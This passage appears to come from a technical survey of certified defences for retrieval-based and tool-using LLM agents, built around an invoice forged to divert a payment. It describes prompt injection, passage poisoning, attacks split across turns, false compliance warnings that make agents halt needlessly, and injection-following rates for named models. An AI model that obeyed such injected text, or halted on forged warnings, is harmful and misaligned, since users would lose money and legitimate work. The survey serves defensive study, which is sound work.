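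An attacker can insert up to $k'$ passages with any content, which push up to $k'$ of the lowest-ranked honest passages off the list. The model's answers to the top $k-k'$ honest passages stay the same. If the leading answer among them is more than $k'$ votes ahead, the inserted passages cannot change the winner. An attacker who overwrites passages in place, as the thief does with the invoice, both removes honest votes and adds false ones. The lead among all $k$ original answers must then exceed $2k'$ to guarantee the same winner.

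Free-text answers are harder to count, because "4,800 euros" and "the amount payable is EUR 4,800" are the same answer in different words. Xiang and colleagues propose two solutions.

**Keywords.** A program extracts the keywords from each separate answer, counts how many answers contain each one, and discards the rare ones. The model then answers the question from the remaining keywords without seeing any passage. For short answers, a keyword must appear in at least a fifth of the answers or at least three, whichever is less.

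Suppose nine answers are honest and one is corrupted, so a keyword must appear in at least two answers to survive. Keywords in two or more honest answers always survive. A keyword in exactly one honest answer survives only if the attacker repeats it. A keyword in no honest answer appears in one answer at most, so the attacker cannot introduce a new one. The certifier runs the model on every set of surviving keywords the attacker could produce and records the worst score. If the attacker controls the survival of more than 15 keywords, the certifier skips this search and scores the question as zero.

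One defense has the model predict the next token separately from each passage, and a program adds up the probabilities. Each passage can add at most 1 to any token's total, so one corrupted passage can't overturn a lead of more than 1. For longer texts, when the lead is small, the program uses the token the model would write without any passages. If an attacker could change whether the program picks this token or the leading one, the certifier follows both choices and scores the worst text that could result.

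Given ten passages and no attack, Mistral-7B answered 71% of 100 short-answer questions correctly with keyword aggregation and 69% without this defence. The certificate for one passage inserted by an attacker covered 38% of the questions, meaning that no such passage could have produced a wrong answer to them. For similar questions in general, this result gives a lower bound of about 30% on the share covered, at 95% confidence. On multiple-choice questions, where matching answers is easy, the model was right on 81% and the certificate covered 71%.

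The certification procedure needs the clean passages and the reference answer, so it can evaluate a system on past cases but cannot certify a new invoice when it arrives. It also assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same passage, but Bjarnason and colleagues found that a temperature of zero does not ensure this in practice.

Isolation without a certificate can still let many attacks succeed. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) tested a plain majority vote over separate answers, which reduced the attack success rate from 57.5% to 38.2% with five passages and to 31.4% with ten.

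### A certificate for an embedding

*PRA-RAG*, from July 2026, votes on embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent a text's meaning, instead of on answers. It forms all 56 sets of three from eight retrieved passages and looks for the set at the centre of the smallest ball that contains more than half of the others. The model receives a weighted average of that set's embeddings and writes only one answer, so the method took about 6 seconds per question in the study's tests, compared with about 26 for RobustRAG's keyword method.

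The proof requires more than half of the sets of three passages to be free of poisoned passages. With one poisoned passage out of eight, 35 of the 56 sets are clean. With two, only 20 are clean, so the proof fails. In a plain vote over the eight separate answers, the six from clean passages would still outvote the two from poisoned passages if the six agreed. The study also reports certified figures for 20 passages with four poisoned, but only 560 of the 1,140 sets are clean, just under half, so the proof's condition does not hold.

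The certificate bounds the angle by which poisoning can turn the averaged embedding. For Mistral-7B on one set of search questions, the average bound was 1.37 radians, or 78 degrees, which is loose because unrelated directions are 90 degrees apart. No theorem connects the angle to the answer, so the certificate guarantees neither accuracy nor a low attack success rate. In tests under attack, the defence raised accuracy from 33% to 63% and reduced the attack success rate from 18% to 1%.

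*PRA-RAG* also has to assume that every set with a poisoned passage lies some distance from the clean sets before it can conclude that the chosen set is clean. An invoice with one changed digit would probably lie very close to the original. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar assumption. It proves that its filter recovers a poison-free majority of the passages if fewer than half are poisoned and each poisoned passage is far enough from every honest one in a second model's internal states. An attacker can work against such assumptions. The attack in *Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) spreads a false claim over passages in different styles and adds one that casts doubt on the evidence for the true answer. It gained most against defences that look for clusters or conflicts.

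### Counting independent sources

Pandey and colleagues' certifier takes a vote on each field of an action, such as the payee, without using embeddings or free text. It counts the parties behind the documents rather than the documents.

Each document $i$ has a dependency set $D_i$, the parties of which any single one could falsify or remove it. The number of independent sources for a fact is the size of the smallest set of parties that includes at least one from every dependency set:

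$$m = \min\{\,|X| : X \cap D_i \neq \emptyset \text{ for all } i\,\}.$$

The smallest set of sources an attacker must compromise to falsify every document is called a minimum hitting set, and $m$ is its size. Suppose an invoice, a confirmation letter, a purchase order and a bank record all name the office-chair supplier, and the first two came from the supplier's mailbox. An attacker has to compromise the mailbox, the order system and the bank to falsify all four, so $m=3$. If the bank copied the name from the supplier's letter, the mailbox and the order system are enough, and $m=2$. The mailbox then controls three of the four documents, so an attacker who compromised only the mailbox would win a majority vote among the documents.

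A compromised party can issue any number of new records, so each party gets one vote per field, however many it sends. When Pandey and colleagues counted records by origin instead, a party that issued two original records got a false value certified against one honest source.

Any errors in this bookkeeping should make $m$ too low rather than too high. Pandey and colleagues recommend assigning all documents of unknown origin to one "unknown" party. They also warn against the usual fast approximation to a minimum hitting set, because it can return a set that is too large, which overstates the protection.

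### When a system may act

Before the agent reads any untrusted document, the certifier uses the user's request to fix the type of action, the transaction, the required sources, and a cap on the amount. Without this step, a forged document could steer the agent to a different transaction, or an attacker could suppress sources until only one remained.

An action is feasible if it fits these fixed terms and corruption of at most $k$ parties would explain every document that contradicts it. By the theorem, a system that must never take a wrong action, whichever $k$ parties the attacker corrupts, may act if and only if exactly one action is feasible.

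The correct action is always feasible, because every document that contradicts it comes from a party the attacker corrupted. So if only one action is feasible, it must be the correct one. If two actions are feasible, the same documents could have arisen in two worlds with different correct actions, and any choice would be wrong in at least one of them. A system that follows this rule therefore abstains only when every safe system must.

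The limit of $k$ corrupt parties applies to all fields together, so checking the fields jointly can settle a case that checking them separately cannot. Suppose at most one party is corrupt. The bank gives account X and the supplier's mailbox gives account Y, so the account field alone is undecided. But the mailbox also gives a total of 48,000 euros, while the purchase order and a signed contract both give 4,800. The mailbox must be the corrupt party, so the bank is honest and X is right. Pandey and colleagues' certifier checks each field separately, which is safe but would refer this invoice to a person.

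For a single field with $N$ independent sources, there are two simple rules. The agreement rule acts only if all $N$ sources give the same value. It cannot accept a false value unless every source is corrupt, but one corrupt source can always force a referral. The threshold rule accepts a value if at most $k$ sources contradict it and no other value passes the same test. The true value always passes, since only the corrupted sources contradict it. A false value has at most $k$ votes and needs $N-k$, so it fails whenever

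$$N > 2k.$$

When $N > 2k$, the system always acts on the true value (exact-value tolerance). When $k < N \le 2k$, it offers only safety with abstention.

### Three sources and five

Suppose the thief's invoice names a shell company as the payee. The purchase order and the bank record name the real supplier, so the vote is two to one. In the five-source case, the signed contract and the carrier's delivery note also name a payee. If the thief corrupts two of the five, those two name the shell company.

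| Sources | Corrupted | Votes, true to false | Agreement rule | Threshold rule, $k=1$ | Threshold rule, $k=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 to 1 | refers | accepts the true name | refers |
| 3 | 2 | 1 to 2 | refers | accepts the false name | refers |
| 5 | 1 | 4 to 1 | refers | accepts the true name | accepts the true name |
| 5 | 2 | 3 to 2 | refers | refers | accepts the true name |

When the threshold is set for one corrupted source, a second corrupted source leads to a fraudulent payment if there are three sources and to a referral if there are five.

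Too few sources give the other two fields, the amount and the account number, for a vote to settle them. Only the purchase order and the invoice give the amount, so the certifier checks that the invoice does not exceed the order by more than a set tolerance. It refuses the 48,000 euros, but would accept a forged total within the tolerance. Only the invoice gives the account number, so the certifier accepts it only if the bank confirms the holder's name and the number is on the department's own list of suppliers. The thief's new account fails this test, so the invoice goes to a person no matter how many sources agree on the name.

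Pandey and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated an attacker who controls one source and revises the attack after each refusal. The certifier made no wrong payments in 2,000 cases. It still paid correctly under one of the six kinds of attack, a substituted supplier, and referred the cases under the other five.

### How often the sources exist

Recovering an exact value when one party is corrupted requires three independent sources, and when two are corrupted it requires five. Only about 15% of the 70,966 sanctions entries have three or more. The share was 22.7% before Pandey and colleagues merged datasets from the same jurisdiction or body. The 15% figure is still an upper limit, because separate authorities may rely on the same information.

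None of the 450 npm packages or the 300 packages from PyPI, the Python package registry, has three sources, although 32% of the PyPI packages had seemed to. About 90% of the well-documented npm packages had exactly two. Two sources are enough for the agreement rule. In a test that replaced the repository named by the registry, the certifier accepted none of the false repositories. But it could only refer these cases, not resolve them, because two disagreeing sources don't show which is right.

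The test with live models used five sources. Each model handled 80 payments, and in 54 of them one document contained an injection. For comparison, each model also read all five documents together and proposed a payment itself.

| Model | Followed the injection, forged document alone | Fraudulent payment, all documents together | Fraudulent payment, certifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
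| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 72% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 accepted the forged document every time it read it alone, but sometimes rejected it when it read it together with the honest documents. A model that reads each document in isolation can't detect contradictions between them, so the vote has to make up for this. In a separate run of 80 payments per model, the certifier paid correctly in 96% to 100% of cases, including those under attack.

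No fraudulent payment occurred in 54 attacks per model, which gives an upper bound of about 5.4% on each model's rate of fraudulent payments at 95% confidence. The stronger claim depends on the theorem, which assumes that nobody can forge a document's origin, the attacker can't reach the department's supplier list, every document is tied to the right transaction, and the model reads honest documents correctly. The injections were scripted, and nobody has yet tested the certifier with live models against an attacker who adapts to them.

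### Questions that no single document answers

Isolation fails when the answer requires combining sources. If a supplier has sent an invoice for 4,800 euros and a credit note for 500, neither document contains the amount due, 4,300 euros. Xiang and colleagues restrict their method to questions that can be answered from one passage, and suggest splitting harder ones into parts. For payments, ordinary code can combine the fields after the vote if someone has written the rule in advance.

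Letting the model read passages in small groups helps, but leaves fewer votes. Ten passages in groups of up to three form four groups, so one corrupted passage leaves three uncorrupted groups against one, but two in different groups produce a tie. Filtering out suspicious passages first can discard evidence that the answer needs. For this reason, accuracy with the filter in *TRIS* (2026) fell 16 percentage points short of no-attack accuracy on a set of questions that require several passages. On two other sets, it came within 2 and 6 points.

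*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) isolates documents only to select which ones to use. The main model answers from each document alone, a second model marks pairs of answers that contradict each other, and a program finds the largest set of documents without a contradiction. If two sets are equally large, the program prefers the one with higher-ranked documents. The main model then reads the chosen documents together, so it can combine their information, but a forged document that gets through selection regains its full influence on the answer.

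If the contradiction detector is perfect and fewer than half of the documents are corrupt, the program selects exactly the honest ones. The theorem for an imperfect detector allows at most a fifth of the documents to be corrupt and limits how often the detector may report a contradiction between two honest answers. This rate must be below 6.25% with ten documents, eight of them honest, and below about 3.1% with 20. Even then, the guaranteed success rate approaches 100% only as the number of documents grows. Shen and colleagues cite 91% accuracy for their detector on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately hard one, but neither figure measures the error rates in the theorem.

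### Answers that do not match

Voting works only if a program can recognise when answers are the same. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu and Ounis, 2026) tested whether embeddings could do this for written explanations, accepting those within an angle of 0.65 radians of a central one. One in ten honest explanations lay more than 0.99 radians from the centre, while the median distance for two kinds of attack was between 0.58 and 0.85. A filter tight enough to exclude the attacks would therefore exclude many honest agents. A stricter output format brought the honest explanations about twenty times closer together but left the attacks as far away as before.

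This favours typed fields such as amounts and account numbers, but even those need care. In one test by Pandey and colleagues, a supplier's name was in Cyrillic letters, and Claude Haiku 4.5 only sometimes transcribed it into Latin letters. The certifier treated the two spellings as different names and referred 4% of cases in that test for this reason.

### One model reads every source

Independent documents do not give independent votes if the same model reads all of them. If the model reads the European "4.800" as 4.8 instead of 4,800, it will misread every document that uses that notation. The theorem is deterministic, but it assumes that the model reads the documents correctly. That assumption holds only with some probability, so the guarantee on the final payment also holds only with that probability.

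Suppose the model misreads an honest document as the forger's value 1% of the time. With three sources, one of them forged, and a threshold set for one corruption, a single misreading gives the forger a majority. This happens in about 2% of cases. With five sources, one of them forged, the model must misread at least three of the four honest documents as the forged value for that value to be accepted. The probability is about 4 in a million if the errors are independent, but 1%, or 2,500 times as high, if one fault affects all the readings at once.

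Pandey and colleagues looked for such faults in 150 payments with five sources. They examined 654 readings of honest documents in each of six configurations, one of which used a different model for every source. No reading gave the attacker's value, and no two readings of the same payment agreed on a wrong one. Their upper bound on the rate of such agreement was 2% of payments per configuration. Since they saw no errors of meaning, they could not estimate how strongly errors are correlated.

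Other work suggests that the correlation can be high when several models judge the same text. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 yes-or-no votes from 28 models on four checking tasks. They measured how strongly errors coincide on a scale from 0 for independent errors to 1 for complete dependence. Repeated samples from one model had a median of 1.00, and open-weight models from different families averaged about 0.6. In their model, a majority of infinitely many voters, each right with probability $p$, still errs with probability

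$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. For $p=0.8$ and $\rho=0.6$ this is about 14%, only a modest improvement on a single voter's 20%.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors coincide more among accurate models and among models from the same developer, so better models may not solve the problem. These studies had many models judge one text, whereas isolation has one model read many texts, so the figures do not carry over directly, but they show that errors should not be assumed independent without a test.

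### A corrupted majority

If most of the sources are corrupt, the attacker wins the vote. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) proves that no cleverer voting rule can avoid this. Suppose five agents split three to two between answers A and B, and the rule treats all agents and all answers alike. If the rule usually sides with the three when the two are corrupt, it must also usually side with the three when the three are corrupt, because the votes look the same in both cases.

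A system can avoid this result by dropping one of its conditions. The agreement rule abstains instead of choosing, so it stays safe as long as one source is honest. A trusted supplier list breaks the symmetry between sources. *The Consensus Trap* proposes that agents take turns writing one shared answer, so that a correct minority can point out an error before the group decides. This improved accuracy considerably when most agents were told to favour a wrong answer. But a corrupted agent's text reaches every later agent. The paper's theoretical result also assumes that honest contributions help more than corrupted ones harm, so it gives no certificate against an attacker who can write anything.

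### Attacks that aim at abstention

An attacker may only want to stop the department from paying anyone. When two sources support a field, corrupting one is always enough to force a referral, and by the theorem no safe system can do better. A certified referral rate for honest documents does not apply under such an attack. *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for agents that plan machine maintenance, limits how often it abstains on ordinary sensor data, but an attacker with access to the sensors made it abstain on 96.1% of queries. The agent took no wrong action, but staff had to handle nearly everything. The paper notes that such an attack is at least detectable, since the referral rate rises far above its normal range.

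An attacker can stop an agent without changing any evidence. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, planted false notices of an urgent compliance hold in text that agents would read while doing legitimate work. The notices stopped Gemini 3 Flash in 9.8% of 51 tasks, and in 86.3% when the prompt also told the agent to put caution first. The same instruction raised the rate from 21.6% to 64.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 27.5% to 41.2% for GPT-5.4.

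Xiao then labelled each piece of text with how much the agent could trust its source, and told the agents to check a warning against authoritative records before stopping. On 15 document tasks with false warnings, Gemini 3 Flash completed 100%, up from 13% under the cautious prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also reached 100%, and GPT-5.4 rose from 33% to 73%. Forging the trust labels had little effect on these tasks. When Xiao changed the approval records, the agents stopped in 93% to 100% of cases, which was correct given the altered records.

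## From single steps to the final answer

The certificates for masking and voting each cover one model call or one decision, but the agent in the accounts department makes many before it pays. If every step has a bound, two rules of probability can combine the bounds into one for the whole run.

### Adding and multiplying

Let $E_t$ be the event that step $t$ fails, for example because the agent picks the wrong tool or misreads an amount. The union bound adds the failure probabilities:

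$$\Pr[\text{some step fails}] \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Pr[E_t].$$

This holds however the steps depend on one another. The chain rule multiplies success probabilities instead:

$$\Pr[\text{no step fails}] \;=\; \prod_{t=1}^{T}\Pr[\text{step } t \text{ succeeds} \mid \text{all earlier steps succeeded}].$$

If every factor is at least $p$, the whole run succeeds with probability at least $p^T$. At 0.95 per step, both bounds fall quickly:

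| Steps in the run | Union bound | Chain rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.08 |

A guarantee of 99% success over 20 steps requires each step to succeed about 99.95% of the time. Proving that by sampling takes nearly 12,000 trials of each step without a failure, partly because the 5% error probability has to be split among 20 certificates. Testing complete runs takes only 299 runs without a failure. When the test cases come from a fixed source, such as last year's invoices, testing complete runs takes far less computation. Combining step bounds is worth the extra computation when the guarantee has to cover alterations that nobody has sampled.

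Both rules bound the probability that no step fails. To guarantee anything about the final output, the certifier must also show that the output is right whenever every step is. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026), which proposes a defence for multi-turn agents, points out that an attacker can split a harmful goal into requests that each look plausible. A thief might first ask the agent to update a supplier's bank details, then a week later send an ordinary invoice payable to the account on file. Each step passes its own check, but the money goes to the thief. The paper also notes that a model can write a refusal while making the forbidden tool call, so checking a step's text does not check its action.

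A bound on the probability that no step fails can also be lower than the true success rate, because an agent can fail a step and still get the right result. For example, an agent that misreads the description of the chairs may still pay the right amount to the right account.

### Every state that earlier steps can leave

*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) presents the union bound and the chain rule together in one theorem. The union bound requires only each step's failure rate over all runs, while the chain rule requires each step's failure rate among runs in which no earlier step has failed. Ordinary conformal calibration does not provide this second rate.

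Multiplying the average success rates of the steps can overestimate how often the whole run succeeds. Suppose each of 20 steps fails in 5% of runs, and no run contains more than one failure. Then every run contains a failure, so the true success rate is 0, but multiplying the 20 average success rates gives 0.36.

An attacker makes the condition harder to meet, because a step can succeed and still leave a trap behind. When the agent opens the right invoice, it has done nothing wrong, but the hidden line about a revised total is now in its history. A certificate for the next step that assumed an honest history no longer applies. The factor in the product therefore has to be

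$$\underline{p} \;=\; \min_{h}\;\min_{\text{alterations in } B}\;\Pr[\text{next step succeeds} \mid h],$$

where $h$ ranges over every history that earlier steps and the attacker can produce together.

Single-call certificates rarely meet this condition. For example, a masking certificate may withstand one substituted token, while an attacker can substitute one token in every tool output. After ten outputs, the agent's history can contain ten substituted tokens, so a call that reads this history is outside the certificate's budget even though the attacker stayed within the per-output limit.

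### A bound for a whole masked run

A program between the tools and the agent can stop the alterations from accumulating. The argument below is derived from the masking bound for a single call, and no experiment supports it. It uses a coupling, in which two random processes share their random draws and we ask how often they stay identical.

The program keeps $k$ randomly chosen tokens of each $n$-token tool output and masks the rest. The agent sees only the masked copy. The attacker may substitute up to $d$ tokens in each output. Now imagine a clean run and an attacked run side by side:

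1. Both runs use the same random draws for the model and the same kept positions for the program.
2. Both start from the same prompt, so the agent makes the same first call, and an honest tool would return the same reply.
3. In the attacked run, the attacker substitutes up to $d$ tokens of that reply. The kept positions miss all of them with probability at least $m=\binom{n-d}{k}\big/\binom{n}{k}$. The agent then reads the same masked text in both runs.
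4. The two histories are still identical, so the agent makes the same next call, and the argument repeats.

The program draws new positions for each output, and the attacker cannot see them in advance. The probability $m$ therefore holds whatever has happened before, which is the condition that the chain rule needs. Over $T$ outputs the runs coincide from start to finish with probability at least $m^T$. If the masked agent gives a correct final output with probability $p$ when nobody interferes, then under attack

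$$\Pr[J(Y')=1] \;\ge\; p-\left(1-m^{T}\right).$$

The formula subtracts instead of multiplying $p$ by $m^T$ because success and coincidence may not be independent. For example, the agent may succeed most often on the masks that show the token the attacker changed.

With 100-token outputs, 10 tokens kept and one substitution per output, $m$ is 0.9. From a clean rate of 0.95, the bound falls as follows:

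| Outputs the attacker can alter | Probability that the runs coincide | Guaranteed success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

The bound is vacuous for 29 or more altered outputs. The row for one output applies to a run of any length, provided the attacker can alter only one output, which may be any in the run. Limiting the total number of substitutions across the whole run therefore strengthens the guarantee greatly. How the attacker divides them among outputs matters little, since five substitutions in a single output leave a bound of 0.53, almost the same as one substitution in each of five outputs.

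The derivation needs all of these conditions:

- **One masked copy per output.** If the agent opens the invoice again and the program draws a new mask, the altered token gets another chance to appear, and the second reading counts as another output. The program can avoid this by storing the masked copy and returning it each time.
- **Hidden randomness.** An attacker who knows which positions the program will keep can put the false token there.
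- **No other route for the raw text.** An error message that quotes the document, a summary by another model that read all of it, or a memory of an earlier run would each break the argument.
- **Substitutions only.** One inserted word shifts every later position, so the masked copies no longer match.
- **Otherwise honest tools.** Each altered reply must be within $d$ tokens of what the honest tool would have returned to the same call.
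- **A cap on the number of outputs.** The cap applies to clean runs. An attacker cannot raise the count by provoking extra calls, because the two runs make the same calls until they part.
- **An unaltered prompt.** If the attacker can also edit the prompt, the program must mask it too, which adds one more factor.
- **A clean rate measured with the masks on.** A rate for the agent that reads full documents is of no use here.

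The last condition is the hardest to meet. As in a single call, most masked copies hide the invoice amount, so the payment task cannot reach a clean rate of 0.95. Even if the program masked more and kept only one token in every 100, the guarantee after ten altered outputs would be only 0.85.

The department could run the whole masked agent repeatedly and take the most common answer. In the long run, this answer is right whenever the bound exceeds one half, which allows five altered outputs but not six. When the bound is 0.54, the vote needs about 800 runs to be right with 99% probability. These runs must be read-only, or the agent could make the same payment hundreds of times. If a thief rewrites the whole invoice, $m$ is zero and the bound gives no guarantee, as with a single call.

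### The multi-turn certificate

*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (August 2026) is the most direct published attempt to improve on the product $\underline{p}^T$. It covers conversations, not tool outputs. An attacker asks for harmful content over several turns and may alter up to five characters in each message. The certificate bounds the probability that the model stays safe on every turn.

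The paper proves that no bound better than the product holds in general. Its counterexample is a memoryless system whose next state, whatever the attacker writes, is a fresh random draw that is safe with probability $p$. The system stays safe for all $T$ turns with probability exactly $p^T$, so no method that knows only the per-turn rate can guarantee more. The safety of real agents need not decay at that rate, but proving a better bound requires verifying some further fact about the agent.

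The certificate relies on two such facts. One is that conversations fall into modes, or clusters of similar states, and the model is safer within a mode than when moving between modes. In the paper's example, a 20-turn conversation has 17 turns within modes at 0.98 and three transitions at 0.7, which gives a bound of 0.24. The plain product at 0.9 per turn gives 0.12, but if transitions are safe only 70% of the time, the worst per-turn rate is at most 0.7. The gain comes entirely from assuming that the attacker causes only three transitions. An attacker who could force one on every turn would reduce the bound to $0.7^{20}$, less than one in a thousand.

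The other fact is "persistence". A state's safety margin is its distance from the nearest unsafe state. A system is persistent with rate $\beta$ if, from every safe state and against every permitted attack, there is a probability of at least $\beta$ that the next state is safe and keeps at least a set fraction of the old margin. The paper proves a bound of $\beta^T$ and presents it as an improvement whenever $\beta > \underline{p}$.

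That case cannot occur. The event behind $\beta$ includes the next state being safe, so for every state and every attack

$$\beta \;\le\; \Pr[\text{next state safe and margin kept}] \;\le\; \Pr[\text{next state safe}].$$

The smallest value of the right-hand side is $\underline{p}$, so $\beta \le \underline{p}$ and the persistence bound is never better than the plain product. The paper nevertheless reports $\beta=0.79$ and $\underline{p}=0.78$ for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. Estimating the two quantities separately can produce such a result, even though their true values must satisfy $\beta \le \underline{p}$.

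The bound that combines modes with persistence has the same problem. Its formula simplifies to the mode bound multiplied by $\beta$ once per transition, so it cannot exceed the mode bound alone. Yet the reported figures after five turns are 0.36 for the combination and 0.34 for modes alone.

The estimates are also weak evidence for a worst-case claim. For each mode, the certifier makes 100 randomly perturbed prompts and counts the safe replies. This estimates the average over random typing errors, not the minimum that $\underline{p}$ requires. Even for the average, 100 samples give a weak guarantee over many turns. If all 100 replies were safe, the exact 95% lower bound would be 0.970 per turn, which falls to 0.74 after ten turns and 0.55 after twenty.

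The published bounds are modest. GPT-4o's certified bound is 0.55 after five turns and 0.32 after ten, and LLaMA-2's falls to 0.02 after twenty. Observed safety was always higher than these bounds. Under an attack that escalates from harmless questions to the harmful request, GPT-4o stayed safe through ten turns in 62% of trials. The paper takes this as confirmation that the bounds hold, although the escalation followed fixed templates, which the paper describes as weaker than the adaptive attack they imitate.

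### Steps that fail together

The union bound is loosest when failures cluster in the same runs. A smudged scan may cause the agent to misread both the supplier's name and the amount, which makes one bad run and not two. For two steps the exact risk is

$$\Pr[E_1 \cup E_2] \;=\; p_1+p_2-q_{12},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are now the two failure rates and $q_{12}$ is the probability that both steps fail. The same clustering does harm in a vote. For two steps that each fail 5% of the time, with a correlation of about 0.3, Li calculates that the risk of at least one failure falls from 9.8% to 8.3%, while the risk that both fail rises from 0.25% to 1.7%. Correlated errors therefore help a chain, which needs every step to succeed, and hurt a group of redundant checks, which needs only one.

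Li measured how failures combine in a two-step pipeline, where a language model first classifies network traffic and then names the variant of the attack. Li tested six open models and two datasets, allowing a 5% failure rate at each step. The union bound limits failed runs to 10%, and on average 7.3% failed. The correlation between the two steps' failures was 0.01 on one dataset and 0.58 on the other. An earlier version of the experiment gave 0.78, but only because the second step's label was a renaming of the first.

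Proving that the true risk is below the union bound takes a lot of data. Li computed exact upper bounds from audits of complete runs. With about 100 to 400 audited runs per setting, the certified risk averaged 12.4%, worse than the 10% already guaranteed. With 1,376 to 3,500 runs, it averaged 8.6%. When Li audited the steps separately and combined the results with an estimate of their overlap, the certified risk was 9.9%, barely below the 10% guarantee.

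With three or more steps, data on pairs cannot settle the risk at all. Li proves this with two imaginary pipelines in which each step fails half the time and each pair of steps fails together 27% of the time:

| Share of runs in which | Pipeline A | Pipeline B |
|---|---|---|
| no step fails | 27% | 4% |
| exactly one step fails | 0% | 69% |
| exactly two steps fail | 69% | 0% |
| all three steps fail | 4% | 27% |
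| at least one step fails | 73% | 96% |

An auditor who logged only how often each step and each pair failed would see the same numbers for both, however long the log.

A safe bound adds up the failure rates and subtracts the overlaps of only enough pairs to connect all the steps without forming a loop, which means two pairs for three steps. For these pipelines it gives $1.5-0.54=0.96$, exactly the risk of pipeline B. Subtracting the overlap of every pair gives $1.5-0.81=0.69$, which is below the true risk of both pipelines. This happens because a run in which all three steps fail is counted three times in the sum of the rates and subtracted three times through the pairs, so it is left out. Li's experiments stop at two steps, so nobody knows yet how much the safe bound gains on a real agent with ten or twenty.

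### Calibrating on whole runs

Conformal methods can avoid combining per-step guarantees by treating the whole run as the unit. *PASC* (Kotte, 2026) does this for pipelines with a fixed number of stages. Each stage gives the correct answer a score that is high when the answer looks unlikely. The method takes the highest score across stages for each calibration case and sets one threshold from these maxima. If a run's highest score is below the threshold, all its scores are, so an ordinary conformal guarantee for a single number covers every stage at once. In a synthetic test with six stages, calibrating each stage separately at 90% gave joint coverage of only about 0.53, close to $0.9^6$.

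On a real three-stage pipeline that finds names in news text, links them to a database and labels their type, all stages were covered in 96.4% of cases, against a target of 90%. Calibrating each stage separately reached 86.5%, and splitting the error budget by the union bound reached 93.4%. With 1,000 calibration cases and no tied scores, the theorem also limits coverage to about 90.1%, so 96.4% suggests many ties or calibration texts that differed from the test texts. With a target of 80%, coverage was 76.6%, below the guarantee. The guarantee is an average over all cases, and coverage was 82% among the fifth of texts that were hardest for the first stage.

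An agent does not have a fixed number of stages. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, allow for this by giving every step $j$ of a run a risk score $S_j$ between 0 and 1, such as one minus the retriever's confidence, and combining the scores into

$$S \;=\; 1-\prod_{j}(1-S_j).$$

The system accepts a run if $S$ is at most a threshold. People or programs audit past runs for failures, and the conformal risk control rule that Rahman and colleagues apply to the fields of a tool call sets the threshold from those runs. The theorem only needs the runs to be exchangeable, so the steps inside a run may depend on one another in any way. A limit of 1% again requires at least 99 audited runs.

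The combined score grows with the length of the run. Twenty steps that each score an unremarkable 0.05 give a combined score of 0.64, while two such steps give 0.10. Under a strict threshold, the system will refer long runs to a person mostly because of their length.

The method counts a loss only for runs it accepts and treats an intervention as no loss. That is reasonable if intervening means handing the case to a person, but Opoku and Banahene also list retrieving again and calling a safer tool as interventions. If an agent retries and then pays the wrong account, the lost money would not count toward the certified risk.

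They also argue that checking only the final answer is not enough. Let $A$ be 1 if the system accepts the run, $V$ be 1 if the final answer visibly fails, and $U$ be 1 if an earlier step failed. Then

$$\Pr[\text{accepted and something failed}] \;=\; \mathbb{E}[AV]+\mathbb{E}[A(1-V)U],$$

and a score that sees only the final answer does not control the second term. The identity is correct, but its importance depends on what $V$ means. If $V$ records whether the payment was truly wrong, the second term counts runs that ended well despite a bad step, and these are not failures of the final output. If $V$ records only what a reader of the answer could notice, the second term includes confident, well-formatted answers that name a thief's account. In that case the remedy may be a better judge, one that compares the account with the department's own records, and not a score for every step.

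Exchangeability can fail as easily for runs as for single decisions. When Li moved a calibrated traffic classifier from one dataset to the other, its prediction sets excluded the true label in every case across all 12 tests, although the model's top answer was still right up to 78% of the time. This failure was easy to notice because 96% to 100% of the prediction sets were empty. An attacker who studies the risk scores would instead try to produce a wrong answer with a normal score.

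Rahman and colleagues' objection to aggregate limits also applies here. A limit on the average risk per run can hold even when the risk is high in a rare kind of run, such as one that changes a supplier's bank details.

### Distortion along a tool chain

Another line of work bounds the total error along a chain instead of the chance that any step fails. *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Fan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives each reply a distortion $\Delta_t$ between 0 (faithful) and 1. The distortion is based on comparing the facts in the reply with the facts it should contain, and on comparing their embeddings. The total over a run is $D(T)=\Delta_1+\dots+\Delta_T$.

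The proof follows a running forecast of the final total, updated after each reply. Such a forecast is a martingale, a random sequence whose expected next value is its present one. If no single reply can move the forecast by more than a constant $c$, then Azuma's inequality limits how far the total can stray from its average:

$$\Pr\!\left[D(T)-\mathbb{E}\,D(T) \;\ge\; c\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\eta)}\right] \;\le\; \eta.$$

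Since the square root of $T$ grows more slowly than $T$, the fluctuations become small relative to the length of a long run.

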